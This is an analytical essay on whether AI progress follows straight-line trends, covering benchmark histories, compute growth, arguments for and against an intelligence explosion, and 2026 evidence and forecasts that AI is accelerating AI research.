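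Progress on the SAT analogies was less dramatic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger language model, answered 65.2% correctly when its input included a few solved examples, and that its largest version scored over ten points higher than one with 13 billion adjustable weights. Without examples, it scored only 53.7%, which *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021) notes was no better than the program from 2006.

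*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (May 2026) states that language models consistently outperform earlier approaches to language tasks. Researchers have had to write much harder tests to tell the models apart. One is Humanity's Last Exam, which sets expert-level questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools. The share of wrong answers had fallen from 92% to about 26% in 22 months, partly because of the tools. That is an average drop of about half per year, compared with a third per year for ImageNet errors.

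## What a straight line implies for timelines and takeoff

Constantin ended the essay by asking about general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do instead of a single task. She saw "no empirical evidence" that the deep learning algorithms of the time would lead to general AI soon. The jumps in performance on images and speech came closest to such evidence. She looked for data on how well programs apply what they learn in one field to another, and found none.

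That missing data limits what we can infer about general AI from the trends. Every series in the essay follows programs that do one kind of task, so neither a steep slope nor a shallow one would have shown how close general AI was. Some people still changed their views because of the posts. In 2018 one reader, who admitted fixating on AlphaGo, wrote that rereading them had slightly lengthened their timelines (estimates of when AI will match or exceed people across most tasks). But the same reader thought that games, where progress had been fastest, were also the field most relevant to general AI.

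### Does general AI need a breakthrough?

In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, Constantin argued separately that a conceptual breakthrough was needed. People can reason with general statements such as "All men are mortal", which requires a concept of a man. She contrasted concepts with percepts, which are clusters of similar data, such as pictures that look like a particular stick figure. A concept has to survive a change in the raw data, such as a switch from images 64 pixels wide to images 128 pixels wide. She also argued that neural networks are simplified versions of probabilistic models. Nobody knew how to give general statements consistent probabilities in those models, so nobody knew how to do it in neural networks either.

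The argument is weakest where it infers what a network can learn from what researchers know how to write down. Constantin recognised that networks might learn to represent objects without anyone understanding how, but she thought this about as likely as finding a cure for cancer by accident in a huge pile of biological data.

A reader replied in April 2017 that networks were already learning what looked like concepts. Researchers using DCGAN, a network that generates images, could average its internal numbers for faces with glasses and use the result to put glasses on a different face. Another network, InfoGAN, had learned to rotate faces after training only on flat pictures. OpenAI had just trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable.

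These examples are still a long way from reasoning with general statements. As another reader pointed out, knowing whether a review is favourable helps predict its wording, so it isn't surprising that the network learned this. But Constantin's argument is much weaker now, because some of the fastest recent progress has been in mathematics and programming, which depend heavily on general statements.

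Constantin's own examples suggest that the Transformer is a minor advance rather than the breakthrough she had in mind. She counted neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, as major advances. Her minor advances were LSTMs, convolutional networks and neural Turing machines, which are all network architectures, like the Transformer. She expected general AI to need at least minor advances, and the Transformer fits that part of her view.

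The best candidate for a major advance is probably the discovery that a network can learn so much from predicting ordinary text. But this was mostly a discovery about training existing kinds of network on far more data, which is the route Constantin doubted.

### Where people are on the line

We can't tell from a straight line how far away human level is, or how long programs will take to get from the level of the weakest people to that of the strongest. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross that range. They started at around 800 Elo points in 1957, the level of a human beginner, although the sources for that rating are poor. In 2006 Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any person has achieved. Over that period, the programs' rating rose by an average of 43 points a year.

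Image recognition progressed much faster. In 2010, the best ImageNet program made over five times as many errors as the better human annotator, and by 2016 the best program made fewer.

Steady progress can also have sudden consequences. Chess programs improved for four decades without beating the world champion, and within another decade no person could compete with the best of them. Anyone who cared only about who won saw an abrupt change, but there was nothing unusual in the ratings when programs overtook people.

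### The slope depends on the growth of compute

Suppose that ability K rises with the logarithm of compute C:

K = b × log₂C.

Each doubling of compute then adds b points of ability, so the slope over time is b times the number of doublings per year.

Moore's law implies a doubling every two years. Epoch AI found that training compute grew only slightly faster before deep learning, doubling about every 20 months. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023.

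| Growth of compute | Doublings per year | Slope compared with Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, doubling every two years | 0.50 | 1 |
| Training compute before deep learning | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 | 2.32 | 4.6 |

With the same returns to compute, today's growth in compute produces a line 4.6 times as steep as Moore's law would. Someone who extrapolated from Moore's law in 2017 would have expected 4.6 years of progress at today's rate to take more than 21 years.

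Much of the fivefold growth in compute comes from developers spending more, which can't continue forever. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, and the line would be a quarter as steep. Progress would slow but not stop, because compute would still be growing exponentially.

Better algorithms would soften the slowdown. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months. That adds two doublings a year to effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Growth in effective compute would then slow from 4.3 doublings a year to 2.6, and the slope would fall by only 40%. The drop would probably be larger, because researchers use new hardware to test algorithms, so slower hardware growth would also slow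 algorithmic progress.

### Felten's argument against an intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Felten answered Good in the second post of his 2018 series for Princeton CITP. Chess ratings had risen in a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, much more intelligent machines would be only slightly better at it. He assumed that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so intelligence at time T grows like T log T. Between year 10 and year 1,000 it would increase about 300-fold, compared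 with 100-fold for a straight line through zero. Felten didn't claim to know that machine design is like this, but he thought it was very plausible and that Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong.

Princeton CITP's readers questioned Felten's choice of scale and objected that AlphaZero, which his graph left out, had overturned the trend. He replied that chess ratings would soon level off on any scale because the best programs were close to perfect play. A player who makes a mistake in only half of their games would draw the other half even against a perfect opponent. They would therefore score at least 25%, which puts them no more than about 200 points below perfection. Ken Regan's research suggested that perfect play would have a rating of around 3,600, and Felten put AlphaZero at about 3,500.

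The levelling off took longer than he expected. AI Impacts reported that by July 2020 the top program on the Swedish list had reached a rating of 3,558, after gaining over 50 points a year since the end of 2016. The reply also makes chess a worse analogy for AI research. If chess has a ceiling just above the best programs, its ratings will flatten for a reason that may not apply to designing machines.

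### What happens when AI does the research

Constantin expected no upward bend because extra GPUs don't make an algorithm smarter per GPU. But AI systems that do research might find better algorithms. In the formula above, with C as effective compute, K rises in a straight line if C doubles at regular intervals. If the doublings come faster each time, K curves upward, even though each doubling still adds only b points. Logarithmic returns therefore don't rule out an explosion, which depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder.

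Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, illustrated this with an example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month on a fixed amount of hardware. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty.

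Eth and Davidson summarised this in a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. One doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. Since the workforce has doubled in the meantime, the time it takes is multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2.

When r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and K is a straight line. K bends upward when r is above 1 and downward when r is below 1. Epoch AI had estimated r for several kinds of software, and the last column below applies the formula to those estimates.

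| Software | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Chess is the only one with an estimate below 1, so Felten chose the example most favourable to his argument. But the estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be on either side of 1. Eth and Davidson's own guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, partly because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training.

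A more serious problem is that researchers had a growing supply of hardware while they made these improvements. If they found better algorithms mainly because they could run more experiments, r would be lower on a fixed amount of hardware. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models with less than a thousandth of its training compute. Eth and Davidson's reply is reasonable, but nobody has tested it with a large automated workforce and no new chips.

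Training time is another obstacle. In the explosive example, the eleventh doubling takes three to four days, and no developer could train a new leading model that quickly today. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without this, so the result makes infinite growth less likely but doesn't imply a slow takeoff.

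Thorstad (2024) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported well enough. That seems fair, given how wide the estimates of r are. But AI software could improve quickly even if each doubling took longer than the last. Eth and Davidson calculated that if the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

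### Has the line bent?

In a study from April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. It used four measures of AI progress: an index that combines many tests, an index of mathematics tests, the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. All but WeirdML showed a jump and a faster trend with the arrival of reasoning models. Several accelerating curves predicted results nearly as well as two straight lines, so we can't tell from the data whether progress moved to a faster line or began to curve.

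The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. Progress on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single line, although the data cover only about a year before reasoning models.

There was good reason to expect the steeper line to flatten, because reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, seems to use compute inefficiently. Giving OpenAI's o1 about 100 times as much compute when answering questions raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. Increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning by the same factor raised the score only from about 33% to 66%.

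The poor return hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. But by July 2025 xAI was apparently using as much compute on it as on the rest of Grok 4's training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total training compute by 5.5. Yet the flattening hadn't appeared by November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that its combined index was still rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

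The strongest evidence of a further speed-up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the increase as about 15 points a year to about 29.

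METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. But other ways of analysing the scores gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

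Google reached a different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. The first finding in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and the second is that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Both companies could be right. Anthropic may be ahead in automating research, or AI may speed up many individual tasks without yet speeding up the whole process everywhere.

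METR's report changed many forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of the model the group published in August 2026 had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers.

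One of their methods extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and still gives a date before the end of 2027. A straight line is therefore compatible with very short timelines. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that if the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

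The group's forecasts have erred in both directions, which is a reason for some caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. In August they were too cautious about AI's contribution to research. METR's data also cover only one year since the slope changed, which is too short to distinguish a steeper straight line from the beginning of a curve.
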